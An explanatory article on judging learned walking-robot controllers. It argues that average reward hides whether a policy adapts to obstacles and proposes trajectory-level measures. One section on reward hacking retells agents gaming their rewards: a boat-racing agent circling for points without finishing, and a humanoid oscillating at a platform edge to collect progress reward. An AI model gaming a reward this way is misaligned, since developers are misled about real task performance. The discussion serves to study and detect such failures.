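# Reward scores as evidence of what a robot has learned: testing whether a controller adapts to obstacles

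## How robots are trained and scored on obstacle courses

Engineers commonly train walking robots by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error. After each small movement, a program computes a reward, a number that is higher when the robot moves the way the engineers want. Training gradually shifts the robot's controller towards movements that bring higher rewards. To judge the finished controller, researchers usually add up the rewards in each run and average the totals over many runs.

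Two robots can get the same average score on the same set of hurdle courses even if only one of them adjusts to the hurdles. One robot slows down and lifts its foot higher before each tall hurdle, which takes a little extra time. The other runs at a fixed pace with a stride that clears most of the hurdles, but it loses a lot of time when it trips over the few that are too tall. The average alone can't be used to tell which robot adjusted, and this matters when either one is put on a course with taller hurdles.

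*Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants* (Crowley, Cole and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a simulated two-legged robot using methods from research on babies learning to walk. It gives a similar example in which two controllers with similar reward functions face a steep slope. One may change its gait on the way to the slope (a prospective adjustment), and the other only after stepping onto it (a reactive adjustment). The paper calls average cumulative reward one of the field's "crude metrics", useful for roughly ranking controllers but not for much else.

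### Sensing, acting and reward

A robot's controller works in a loop. At each time step, the sensors deliver a list of numbers called the observation, and a function turns it into an action, which is a list of commands for the motors. The motors then move the body, and the sensors deliver a new observation. The function is called the policy, or learned controller. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, defines the policy as the rule for choosing actions. In current robots it is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's parameters.

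In *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, a humanoid's policy runs 50 times a second. It receives a depth image of 16 by 24 points and the last five body readings, each containing 77 numbers (joint angles and speeds, the tilt and turning of the body, the commanded direction and the previous action). It outputs 23 numbers, one for each joint it drives.

During training one more number arrives at each step: the reward. The designers write a formula for it, and the formula might add points for forward speed and subtract some for wasted effort. One attempt at the course, from the start until a fall or a time limit, is an episode. The full record of an episode, with its states, actions, contacts and rewards in order, is a trajectory, written τ. The return is the sum of the rewards along it:

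$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]$. Researchers can't compute this expectation exactly for a walking robot, so they run N episodes and use the mean return, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R(\tau_i)$, as the reward score. Training algorithms often shrink later rewards by a factor between 0 and 1, but nothing below depends on that.

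The score discards most of the data from each episode. A ten-second episode at 50 steps per second, with 77 body readings per step, produces 38,500 readings, not counting the depth images. The return is one number, which the score then combines with the returns from all the other episodes. Many teams also report a success rate, which records each episode only as a success or a failure. *Barkour* (2023), an obstacle course for four-legged robots, bases its scoring on dog agility contests, using a time with penalties for breaking the rules.

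How does the reward change the policy? In their review of the field, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, name proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, as the predominant algorithm. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy, with some randomness in its actions, and record what happens.
2. For each action, compare the rewards that followed with a learned forecast of what usually follows from that situation. The difference is the action's advantage.
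3. Adjust the parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely, while limiting how far the new policy can move from the old one.

Nothing in this cycle refers to obstacles. Training will tend to make the network use information about the terrain if that helps it pick actions with a higher advantage, but does little to encourage this if a fixed gait works about as well.

The cycle also takes thousands of hours of practice, according to Frey and colleagues. A physical robot would wear out or break long before the end, so engineers do the training in a simulator, a program that computes how the body moves and what forces act at its feet. To prepare a policy for a real robot, they vary the simulated conditions during training so that the policy does not depend on one exact set of physical properties. A simulator can also log every joint angle and footfall exactly, which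 is useful to anyone studying the robot's behaviour.

### What a controller can sense

Robots have two kinds of senses. Proprioception covers the robot's own body, using joint encoders to measure joint angles, an inertial unit to measure turning and acceleration, and contact sensors to detect when a foot touches the ground. Exteroception covers the robot's surroundings, using depth cameras or laser scanners. In simulation, designers can give the policy a list of terrain heights instead of camera data.

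Blind locomotion, as defined in *SleepWalking* (2026), means crossing uneven ground with no exteroceptive measurements and no map of the terrain. A blind controller has only proprioception, but it can still get information about an obstacle once a foot hits it. The two-legged robot in *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2021) climbed a wide variety of real stairs blind. An open-loop controller plays out a fixed motion that no sensor reading affects.

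A robot that reaches the end of a course may have adjusted to the terrain ahead, reacted to what it touched, or repeated one motion that happened to be good enough. Having a camera does not prove that the robot adjusted to the terrain ahead, because a policy can receive terrain heights at every step and still make almost no use of them.

### DeepMind's obstacle courses of 2017

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) presents a well-known early example of this kind of training, built at DeepMind. Current robots do far more, but the example's parts are simple enough to explain in full.

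Researchers at the time usually designed a reward by hand for each skill, and a slight change to the formula could produce quite different behaviour. Heess and colleagues wanted to know whether a simple reward would be enough if the surroundings were sufficiently varied. Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) described the goal as "moving forward without falling" in *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, an account for general readers.

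The training used three simulated bodies. The Planar Walker has two legs and six driven joints and cannot move sideways. The Quadruped has four legs and eight driven joints. The Humanoid is much harder to control, with 28 degrees of freedom, 21 of them driven.

The courses contained hurdles to jump or climb, gaps, platforms to leap onto or crouch under, slalom walls to walk around, and stretches of mixed ground with ramps and hills. A program generated a new course for every episode, drawing the obstacles at random from ranges the researchers set. Those ranges, and how often each kind of obstacle appears, define the training distribution. Because the course changes every episode, a policy cannot memorise where the hurdles stand, but it could still rely on a single gait that copes with the typical hurdle wherever it stands.

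The policies received information about the terrain well ahead of the body. For the Planar Walker, these were the heights at 50 evenly spaced points, from 2 metres behind the body to 8 metres ahead. The other two bodies had a grid that reached 5.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to each side, with fewer points further out. Heess and colleagues split the network into two parts, one receiving only proprioceptive information and the other only exteroceptive information, such as the terrain. They found that this greatly sped up learning compared with a simple undivided network.

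For the Planar Walker, the reward at each step was

$$r = 10\,v_x + 0.5\,n_z - |\Delta_h - 1.2| - 10\,I[\Delta_h < 0.3] - 0.1\,\|u\|^2$$

Here $v_x$ is forward speed, $n_z$ runs from 1 for an upright torso to −1 for one that is upside down, and $\Delta_h$ is the height of the torso above the feet. The indicator $I$ is 1 when the torso has sunk below 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the torques at the joints. Posture adds very little to the reward compared with speed. An upright walker with its torso at 1.2 earns 10.5 points per step at 1 metre per second and 20.5 at 2 metres per second, before the torque penalty.

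The Humanoid's formula is similar. It rewards forward speed up to a cutoff, usually 4 metres per second, adds 0.02 per step for staying up, and subtracts small amounts for torque, for speed itself and for straying from the middle of the track.

Neither formula has a term for obstacles, so a hurdle affects the return only by slowing the walker or knocking it over. A walker that clears a hurdle with a careful, well-timed jump earns the same return as one that scrapes over it at the same speed, with the same posture and effort. Current rewards can be much more specific. The one Lyu and colleagues use for their humanoid has 23 weighted terms, including one that subtracts points whenever the horizontal force on a foot exceeds half the vertical force, which is roughly what happens when a robot stubs its toe on a step.

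### How Heess and colleagues judged the result

They used average returns for some questions and video for others.

Heess and colleagues first compared the effects of presenting hurdles in different orders of difficulty. They trained one Planar Walker policy on courses that mixed low and high hurdles at random, and another on courses where the hurdles grew taller along the track. During training, they tested both policies on a course of low hurdles and a course of tall ones. The policy trained on gradually rising hurdles improved faster, and average return is a reasonable measure of learning speed. A rising return on tall hurdles also means that the policy was getting over more of them, or getting over them faster. But the return curves cannot show whether it had begun to fit each jump to the hurdle in front of it.

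In a second comparison, which tested robustness, Heess and colleagues trained Planar Walker and Quadruped policies either on flat ground or on hurdles, then varied the ground friction, the rubble on the surface, the strength of the body's motors, and the slope of the track. Policies trained on hurdles tended to earn higher returns under these changes, though the advantage was notable only in some cases. This is the main quantitative support for the idea that varied terrain produces sturdier gaits, and it seems fair to accept it as a trend.

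The published returns are weaker evidence that a policy adjusts to obstacles than they may look, because the terrain heights in the policies' observations did not include the rubble or the slope. A policy that did well could not have prepared for these changes in advance, so it must have either had a gait with some margin for error or reacted quickly through proprioception. The returns are also normalised separately for each condition, so they can be used to compare policies on rubble, for example, but not to tell whether rubble was harder than a slope.

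Both comparisons use policies that Heess and colleagues call "representative" without explaining how they chose them. This may not matter much for the two simpler bodies, since the team reports that the Planar Walker's skills emerged robustly across seeds (the random starting points of separate training runs) and that the Quadruped varied only a little.

The descriptions and videos are better evidence that the policies used the terrain heights. By the end of training, the Planar Walker was jumping hurdles nearly as tall as its own body. The Quadruped climbed some obstacles and walked around others, though its reward was mainly for moving forward. It is hard to see how a fixed gait could do either on a new course. But one of DeepMind's published animations shows the Planar Walker repeatedly trying to climb a wall, which could equally be a reaction to contact. Heess and colleagues report no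 run with the terrain heights withheld, and no measurements of where the feet landed before hurdles of different heights. Based on the videos, adjustment is likely for the tallest obstacles but uncertain for ordinary ones, which a routine stride might clear anyway.

The evidence for the Humanoid is more limited, and its behaviour more varied. Its gaits differed widely between runs with identical settings. Some of these differences accompanied differences in learning speed or final performance. Heess and colleagues suggest that the others were alternative ways of solving the same task. They obtained several agents for each terrain that performed well and looked good, though their video also includes less attractive solutions. They tested robustness on courses with unfamiliar obstacle statistics, see-saws and random pushes to the torso. Their assessment of "moderately large levels of robustness"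 was qualitative, based on watching the agents.

All of this took place in simulation, and walking robots have since improved a lot on real ground. The humanoid in *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) climbs a wall 96% as high as itself and changes its approach when obstacles shift by about half a metre during the run. Lyu and colleagues report 98 successes in 100 physical trials over stairs, a platform, a gap and stepping stones. The robot in *HC2Robot* (2026) completed 20, 19 and 17 out of 20 runs on three mixed courses of increasing difficulty, whose arrangements it had not encountered in training.

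## Why different behaviours can earn the same score

Robots that behave very differently can earn the same reward score because of the way the score is defined.

### One number, many policies

On a randomly generated course, the expected return involves two averages. If p(c) is the probability of getting course c, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_c p(c)\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)\mid c]$$

The outer sum averages over courses, and the expectation averages over the trajectories the policy might produce on one course. So a policy can do worse on courses with tall hurdles and better on flat ones without changing J.

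There is also a lot of freedom within a single trajectory. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a form of the score that makes this easy to see. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,F(s,a)$$

The reward formula fixes the reward r(s, a) for each state-action pair, so the score is a sum of visit counts weighted by those rewards. With a thousand state-action pairs, the score gives one equation for a thousand unknown counts. Physics rules out many combinations of counts but usually leaves many others. If a robot earns the same reward for lifting its foot 10 cm as for lifting it 25 cm, a policy can swap one for the other wherever both clear the ground, and its score stays the same.

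This argument gets weaker near the maximum possible score. If adjusting to obstacles earns strictly more than any other behaviour, only policies that adjust can reach that maximum. But nobody knows the maximum for a walking robot on random terrain, and Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, observe that agents often reach the same return yet behave very differently. They measured how fragile such policies are. They trained policies for four simulated bodies with PPO and several variants, then applied many alternative training updates to a policy and recorded the return after each one. For the two-legged Walker2D, these returns had a standard deviation of about 799 with ordinary PPO and 196 with a variant that penalises heavy-tailed forecasts of the return, although the two had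 comparable ordinary scores. Similar scores can therefore hide a large difference in how much a small change to the network would harm performance. Jabs and colleagues did not measure the gaits themselves, so their results are not direct evidence about how a controller responds to obstacles.

### What counts as adaptation

A policy adapts to the size of an obstacle if changing only the size changes the robot's approach in a way that keeps the outcome good. The approach is what the robot does before it touches the obstacle: its speed, the length of its last steps, where it plants one foot and how high it lifts the other.

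More formally, let a(g) be the robot's usual approach to an obstacle of size g, and let S(a, g) be the probability that it gets over an obstacle of size g using approach a. For a small obstacle g₁ and a large one g₂, adaptation requires

$$a(g_2) \neq a(g_1) \quad\text{and}\quad S(a(g_2), g_2) > S(a(g_1), g_2)$$

The robot approaches the large obstacle differently from the small one, and gets over it more often than it would using its approach to the small one.

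A robot that lifts its feet 40 cm at every step may clear everything on the course without ever changing its approach, so its gait is robust but not adaptive. A robot that shortens its steps before tall hurdles but trips just as often does respond to their size, but the response doesn't help it. A reactive adjustment may well save a robot from a fall, even though the robot approached that hurdle the same way as any other.

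This does not make adaptation better in itself. If no obstacle is ever taller than 35 cm, the high-stepping robot is safe, though it probably wastes energy. The difference matters for predicting what the robot will do with a 45 cm obstacle.

The word "only" in the definition matters. On one of DeepMind's 2017 courses, the hurdles grew taller along the track. A walker that gradually lost speed for an unrelated reason would have approached the taller hurdles more slowly, and a plot of its speed against hurdle height would have looked like adaptation.

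*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) uses two simulated agents, one of which copies the other's movements, to illustrate the general problem. Watching them move together does not reveal which one is the leader, so the analyst forces the red agent to go left. If the blue agent goes right anyway, blue is probably the leader. The equivalent test for a robot is to replace a 20 cm hurdle with a 40 cm one without changing the rest of the course or the starting position.

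### A worked example

Suppose an episode lasts 20 seconds, the reward is the number of metres covered, and an obstacle stands every 4 metres. Each obstacle is tall with probability q. A slow robot walks at 0.8 metres per second and clears every obstacle, so it always covers 16 metres. A fast robot runs at 1.6 metres per second, clears the low obstacles and falls at the first tall one. If it meets no tall obstacles, it covers 32 metres, reaching the eighth obstacle just as time runs out.

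The fast robot always covers the first 4 metres. It covers each further stretch of 4 metres only if every obstacle so far was low, which for k obstacles has probability (1 − q)^k. Its mean return is therefore

$$4\sum_{k=0}^{7}(1-q)^k = \frac{4\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^8\bigr)}{q}$$

Another robot adapts by slowing from its usual 1.6 metres per second to 0.8 for the 4 metres before each tall obstacle, which it then clears.

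| Share of tall obstacles (q) | Slow robot | Fast robot | Fast robot: episodes with a fall | Adapting robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 m | 32.0 m | 0% | 32.0 m |
| 0.1 | 16 m | 22.8 m | 52% | 29.2 m |
| 0.21 | 16 m | 16.2 m | 81% | 26.7 m |
| 0.5 | 16 m | 8.0 m | 99% | 21.6 m |

When one obstacle in ten is tall, the fast robot easily outscores the slow one, even though it falls in more than half of its episodes. When one in two is tall, it scores half as much as the slow robot. The ranking flips when the proportion of tall obstacles, q, is near 0.21. Neither robot has changed, so the ranking depends on the mix of obstacles as well as on how the robots behave.

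When the two scores are equal, a reader could still distinguish these robots from a histogram of their returns. The slow one covers 16 metres every time, while the fast one covers only 4 metres in about a fifth of its episodes and the full 32 in nearly another fifth. But a histogram wouldn't distinguish two versions of the slow robot, one that lifts its feet just high enough for each obstacle and one that lifts them very high at every step, because both cover exactly 16 metres in every episode, whatever the value of q. Someone would have to look at how they move.

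The adapting robot's higher score doesn't prove that it adapts either, because at q = 0.1 a robot that stepped high all the way at a steady 1.46 metres per second would also score 29.2 metres.

Trained controllers can show the same kind of trade-off as the fast robot. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) gives examples in which a locally optimal policy is unstable under some settings of the physics, because such a policy has a higher expected return over the whole range of tasks. In one example, a policy trained with PPO oscillates and drifts.

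### When slowing down costs reward

In the example, the robot that slows down for tall obstacles earns more. With other rewards, slowing down can be a loss. Many teams give the robot a commanded speed and reward it for staying close to that speed. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARG*, a controller that takes four-legged robots over gaps and narrow beams, use the term

$$e^{-4\,|v^* - v|^2}$$

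where v\* is the commanded velocity and v the actual one. The term equals 1 when the two match. If the robot slows by 0.3 metres per second, it falls to e^(−0.36), or about 0.70, so the robot forfeits 30% of this term at every step until it speeds up again. Slowing by 0.1 costs only 4%, and slowing by 0.5 costs 63%.

Slowing down is still worthwhile only if the robot would otherwise lose more points on average. At 50 steps per second, slowing by 0.3 metres per second for one second loses about 15 points. A fall with ten seconds left in the episode loses up to 500, so slowing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a fall by more than about 3 percentage points. A stumble loses far fewer points. If the commanded speed is 1 metre per second and the robot trips, stops for a fifth of a second and then carries on, it loses about 10. The reward therefore favours slowing down for obstacles that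 would knock the robot over, but not for those that would only make it stumble.

This reward term depends only on speed, so a robot can lift its foot higher or move its last footstep closer to the obstacle without losing any of that reward. This is relevant to Cassie, the simulated biped that Crowley and colleagues trained on their test obstacles with a fixed command of 0.8 metres per second.

On the hardest ground, rewarding speed can produce a robot that does not cross. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a humanoid trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tends to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. When an exponential speed term was its only incentive to move forward, it never got across. The shape of the exponential may be part of the reason. With Dong and colleagues' version and a command of 1 metre per second, a robot earns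 0.02 per step for standing still and 0.04 for creeping forward at 0.1 metres per second, a small gain for the risk of a fall. In Chen and colleagues' reward, a robot that stands upright with no command to turn also keeps earning the posture and turning-rate terms, which together carry more weight than the forward-speed term.

To fix this, they added a bonus for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the command. They say this lets the robot slow down without penalty, which is slightly too strong, because the reward still includes the original speed term, with a larger weight than the bonus. If that term were as narrow as Dong and colleagues' version, a robot that slowed by 0.3 from a command of 0.8 would lose 17% of the two terms combined, instead of 30% of the speed term alone.

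Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *APEX* for a humanoid learning to climb platforms 0.55 to 0.85 metres high. They trained the same skill with different task rewards, keeping the weights and other settings identical. The policy rewarded for matching a forward speed got stuck at the platform's edge. Its reward had risen during training, so a learning curve alone would have shown some progress.

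### Rewarding arrival instead of speed

In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) argued that a robot has to change its speed before and after jumping a gap, and that it should be free to slow down or stop where the ground is dangerous. Rewarding a constant speed makes both behaviours harder to learn.

They gave their four-legged robot a target position and a time limit. In training, an episode lasted 6 seconds, and the main reward came only in the last second:

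$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \|x - x^*\|^2}$$

Here x is the robot's position and x\* is the target. This reward did not depend on how the robot got there, though smaller penalties for effort, collisions and jerky movement applied throughout. For comparison, Rudin and colleagues trained one set of policies to track a speed and another with the position reward given at every step. They trained a separate policy for each type of terrain, then looked for the hardest version it could cross in at least 95% of attempts.

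| Terrain | Speed tracking | Position, rewarded at every step | Position, rewarded only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, step height | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope, angle | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 0.20 m |
| Obstacles to walk around, length | 0.35 m | failed | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

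The differences are very large for gaps and pits, even though the test was more lenient for speed tracking, where a robot passed even if it crashed after covering 4 metres. The policies in the middle column were rewarded for closeness at every step, which encourages the robot to arrive as fast as possible, and they did worse than speed tracking on stairs and slopes. So the timing of the reward accounts for much of the gain.

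The approach made training less stable, and a different random seed could make a run fail. The policies also learned to walk in only one direction and turned round instead of stepping sideways or backwards. The physical robot crossed a 0.6 metre gap and climbed a 0.55 metre box, but its success rates on the harder terrains were lower than in simulation, and climbing required a motion capture system.

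These results show that the speed reward was limiting the robot's performance. They are weaker evidence of adaptation as defined above, because Rudin and colleagues report the largest gap each policy could cross but don't compare how it handled narrow and wide gaps. A policy trained only on gaps might take the same long leap over all of them.

### Three reasons a robot may not adapt

If a robot scores well but turns out not to adapt, there are three possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

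**The reward formula gives no credit for adapting, or penalizes it.** An engineer can check this by applying the formula to two trajectories over the same obstacle, one with an adjustment and one without. If the adjustment doesn't raise the return, longer training is unlikely to produce it.

**The course doesn't require adaptation.** In the worked example, the fast robot and the adapting robot both score 32 metres when q = 0, so training favours neither. To check for this problem, the engineer can look for the best fixed gait and compare its return with the best known return on the training courses. If the two are very close, the course needs more or larger obstacles.

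**Training failed to find the adapting behaviour.** At q = 0.1 the adapting robot earns 29.2 metres and the fast robot 22.8, so a training run that ends with the fast robot has missed a behaviour that both the reward and the course favour. This happened in one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, where they rewarded a policy for completing the climb and added a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. The reward clearly favoured climbing, and climbing was the only way to cross the platform, but the policy never found the right sequence of movements.

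Training can fail because of how the environment is set up, as well as from bad luck or too little practice. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) treat a learned policy as a product of both the algorithm and the environment. They document how choices such as the robot's starting positions, the rule for ending an episode and the limits on motor torque contribute to brittle results.

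A new reward can fix the problem even if the old one didn't discourage adaptation. Chen and colleagues' humanoid would probably have earned more by crossing the stepping stones than by standing in front of them, even under the original reward. If so, it halted largely because training failed, and the new bonus helped by making the first attempts worthwhile. The same could be true of Rudin and colleagues' speed-tracking robot at a wide gap, since a successful leap would have earned more than falling in. Comparing the returns of specific trajectories is a better test of the reward than retraining with a different one.

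### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

AI safety researchers have named two other kinds of mismatch between reward and behaviour, and a failure to adapt is easily confused with both.

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking as poor performance on the true reward caused by optimising an imperfect stand-in for it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case in which an agent was trained on the score of a boat-racing game. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race. Wang and colleagues saw something similar on their platforms. When they rewarded any movement towards the goal, the humanoid learned to retreat abruptly from the edge and advance again slowly, collecting reward as it advanced but never climbing.

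The high-stepping robot does nothing of this kind, since it crosses the obstacles as its engineers wanted. The fast robot is a less clear case. If the engineers want crossings without falls and use distance as a stand-in, then at q = 0.1 distance ranks the fast robot above the slow one, while the true aim ranks the slow one higher. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards "hackable" when two policies exist that they rank in opposite orders. This definition is very easy to meet. They prove that if all policies with random choices are allowed, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them ranks all policies equally. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to predict whether the policy that training produces will perform well or badly.

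In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use "goal misgeneralisation" to describe an agent that keeps its capabilities in conditions unlike its training but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

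A walking robot would show the same fault if it ran past a target beside the first hurdle after training in which the target always stood behind the last one. A robot that trips over hurdles taller than any in training is still heading the right way but has reached the limit of its skill. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalisation. A robot that does not adapt need not fail at all. The high-stepping robot can have the right goal and a high score on every course until it meets an obstacle taller than its step.

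## What recorded trajectories reveal

A robot that hits a hurdle and recovers may lose almost no reward. In the worked example, the fast robot covers 32 metres in 20 seconds if it meets only low obstacles. Suppose its shin strikes one of them, its torso pitches forward by 40 degrees, and its speed drops from 1.6 to 0.9 metres per second, then rises steadily back to 1.6 over the next second. The robot loses 0.35 metres, or about 1% of its return, so its score is almost the same as for a run without a collision. In the trajectory, the contact, the tilt and the drop in speed appear within a few time steps of each other.

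### What to record and how to read it

For a hurdle course, a useful log records the body's speed and tilt, each joint's angle and torque, and the force on every part of the robot that touches something at every time step. It also includes the position and height of each obstacle. An analyst can then plot speed or foot height against distance to the hurdle instead of time, so that fast and slow runs line up. Crowley and colleagues use curves of speed and foot placement to study Cassie.

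| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before and on the obstacle | Average forward speed over the last metre or two of the approach, and again during the crossing | Whether the robot slowed down before contact or only afterwards |
| Foot placement | Distance from the last footfall to the obstacle, and height of the other foot as it passes over | Whether the last steps vary with the obstacle, and how close the robot came to tripping |
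| Collisions | Number and force of contacts by shins, thighs or torso, and of sideways blows to the feet | Scraping or bumping over an obstacle |
| Near-falls | Time steps in which the torso tilts past a limit or the legs fold up under the body | Recoveries that a success rate counts as ordinary successes |
| Jerk | Rate of change of acceleration | Shaking and abrupt corrections |
| Path length | Total distance moved by the body, a foot or a hand | Detours and back-and-forth movement |
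| Energy | Torque times joint speed, added up over joints and time | The cost of a gait, such as stepping high everywhere |

An average over a whole run can hide how a robot behaves near obstacles. *TACT-ful* (2026), which presents a humanoid controller, reports the root-mean-square difference between actual and commanded speed. Suppose one robot walks 0.15 metres per second too slowly for an entire 20-second run. Another matches the commanded speed except during the one second before each of five hurdles, when it walks 0.3 metres per second too slowly. Both have a root-mean-square error of 0.15 metres per second, although only the second robot changes speed near the hurdles.

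*Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) reports the mean ground clearance of the swinging foot over 10 metres of terrain, which describes the gait as a whole but not the step over any one obstacle. The margin by which the foot clears each hurdle is more informative. If a robot lifts its foot to 45 cm every time, it clears hurdles of 20, 30 and 40 cm by 25, 15 and 5 cm. A robot that adjusts its step to each hurdle might clear all three by about 8 cm. A margin that shrinks by as much as the hurdle height increases therefore suggests a fixed step.

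Collision counts depend on how a collision is defined. Dong and colleagues penalise a stumble when the horizontal force on a foot is more than four times the vertical force. Lyu and colleagues penalise their humanoid when the horizontal force is more than half the vertical force, a threshold an eighth as high, so stumble counts from the two teams would not be comparable. A policy can also learn to avoid only the exact pattern of forces that its reward penalises. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, for example, a foot that hits a step with a horizontal force three times the vertical force does not count as stumbling. It therefore helps to include some measures that the training reward left out.

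Jerk needs care because it is so sensitive to errors in the data. If the log gives a position x every Δt seconds, four successive readings give the estimate

$$j_t = \frac{(x_{t+3} - x_t) - 3\,(x_{t+2} - x_{t+1})}{\Delta t^3}$$

At 50 readings per second, a one-millimetre error in a single position reading changes the jerk estimate by 125 to 375 m/s³. A simulator's exact log avoids this problem, but jerk values from a physical robot depend heavily on how the engineers filtered the data. Every footfall also produces a spike in jerk, so comparisons make most sense between gaits of similar speed.

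Smooth movement is not necessarily efficient. *ROOT* (2026) computes jerk from a physical robot's joint angles, but warns that jerk alone does not establish energy efficiency without measurements of torque or power. *TACT-ful* calculates mechanical power by multiplying torque by speed at each joint and adding up the absolute values. A faster robot usually needs more power, so energy per metre is a fairer comparison.

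### Fast but unstable

In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) describe stair-climbing trials with a physical four-legged robot built by their company, ANYbotics. In these trials, a new training method eliminated shank (lower leg) collisions, which can damage the robot, while its climbing performance stayed about the same. Climbing performance alone would therefore not have shown the improvement. On another ANYbotics robot, the method reduced shank collisions by 63% compared with a rival training method.

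The new method uses near-falls. During training, a second network learns to predict a cost that rises when the torso tilts by more than 60 degrees, when part of a leg comes within 35 cm of the centre of the body, or when a thigh or shank touches something with a force above 1 newton. The policy then gets more practice in conditions with a high predicted cost, while the reward formula stays the same. In the team's simulated tests, an episode counts as a failure only if the torso touches something, so a robot could bump its shanks on every step and still have a perfect success rate.

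Speed can also distinguish between policies that both fail. Dong and colleagues trained versions of MARG with six different sets of inputs, which varied in whether they included information such as body velocity, foot contact and a map of the surrounding terrain. They then commanded each version to cross gaps, stones and balance beams at 0.9 metres per second, and recorded success, average speed and distance over 50 runs.

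Three of the six versions almost never succeeded and did not get far, so success and distance barely distinguish them. Two of them failed in ways that would lead an engineer to look for different faults. The one with no body velocity kept stalling, so its average speed was far from the command, while the one with no terrain map moved fast and often ran straight into the terrain or fell into a gap.

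The reward score ranked the six sets of inputs correctly, falling steadily from the first to the sixth, which had no map. But it couldn't show that one robot had stopped and another had rushed ahead. Average speed is also limited as evidence, because a run that ends in the first gap probably consists mostly of the approach. A plot of speed against distance to the gap would show whether the robot without a map slowed down at all.

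### Similar success, different movements

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) applied measures of this kind to six learned policies controlling simulated two-armed robots on eight tasks. In the box-packing task, the two best policies were π0.5, a large model pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned, with a success rate of 0.54, and ACT, which learns a single task, with a rate of 0.48. Each rate had an uncertainty of about ±0.14, so the test could not show which policy was better.

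| Pack Box | Success | Jerk of the hand | Path length of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.54 | 27.6 m/s³ | 4.6 m |
| ACT | 0.48 | 6.8 m/s³ | 1.7 m |
| Human operators | successful runs only | 28.2 m/s³ | 1.3 m |

ACT's jerk was a quarter of π0.5's, and its path was less than half as long. Path length is the better evidence that ACT moved more economically, because the people who demonstrated the task by remote control also took a short path, but their jerk was about the same as π0.5's. *RoboEval* attributes ACT's low jerk to smoothing in how learned policies generate actions rather than to better control. The policies' averages include failed runs, so part of the gap in path length could come from what each policy does after something goes wrong.

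Across all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate led in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures (33%). If rankings on these measures were unrelated to success, the most successful of the six policies would lead about 17% of the time. Success was therefore somewhat associated with better movement, which weakens the result as evidence against success rates. Some measures also nearly duplicate each other. The three kinds of path length correlate at 0.95 or higher, and the two kinds of jerk at 0.96, so a policy that does well on one tends to lead on several.

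A good value on a metric can even be a sign of failure. In a handover task, the model GR00T had the fewest slips, zero, but it never completed the task and on average got through only 1% of it. A robot can't drop an object it hasn't picked up. Similarly, a walking robot that stops in front of every hurdle will have no collisions.

One response is to calculate the measures for successful runs only. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, did this with a model that watches a video of a run and estimates progress on the task, Φ, from 0 to 1. Their efficiency measure is approximately

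$$\Phi_T \cdot \frac{\Phi_T - \Phi_0}{\sum_t |\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}|}$$

where Φ₀ is the progress at the start and Φ_T at the end. A run that goes steadily from 0 to 1 gets 1. A run that reaches 0.6, slips back to 0.3 and then finishes has a total variation of 1.6, so it gets 0.63.

Ji and colleagues ran each policy 50 times on a task in which a simulated robot passes a microphone from one hand to the other. On a scale of 0 to 100, DP's successful runs had an average efficiency of 94.9, against 88.4 for π0 and 84.5 for RDT. But DP succeeded in only 44% of its runs, while π0 succeeded in 98% and RDT in 100%. Ji and colleagues suggest that DP works very well when nothing goes wrong but recovers poorly when something does. If so, DP's average excludes its difficult runs because they failed, while the averages for π0 and RDT are lower because they include runs in which the robot had to recover.

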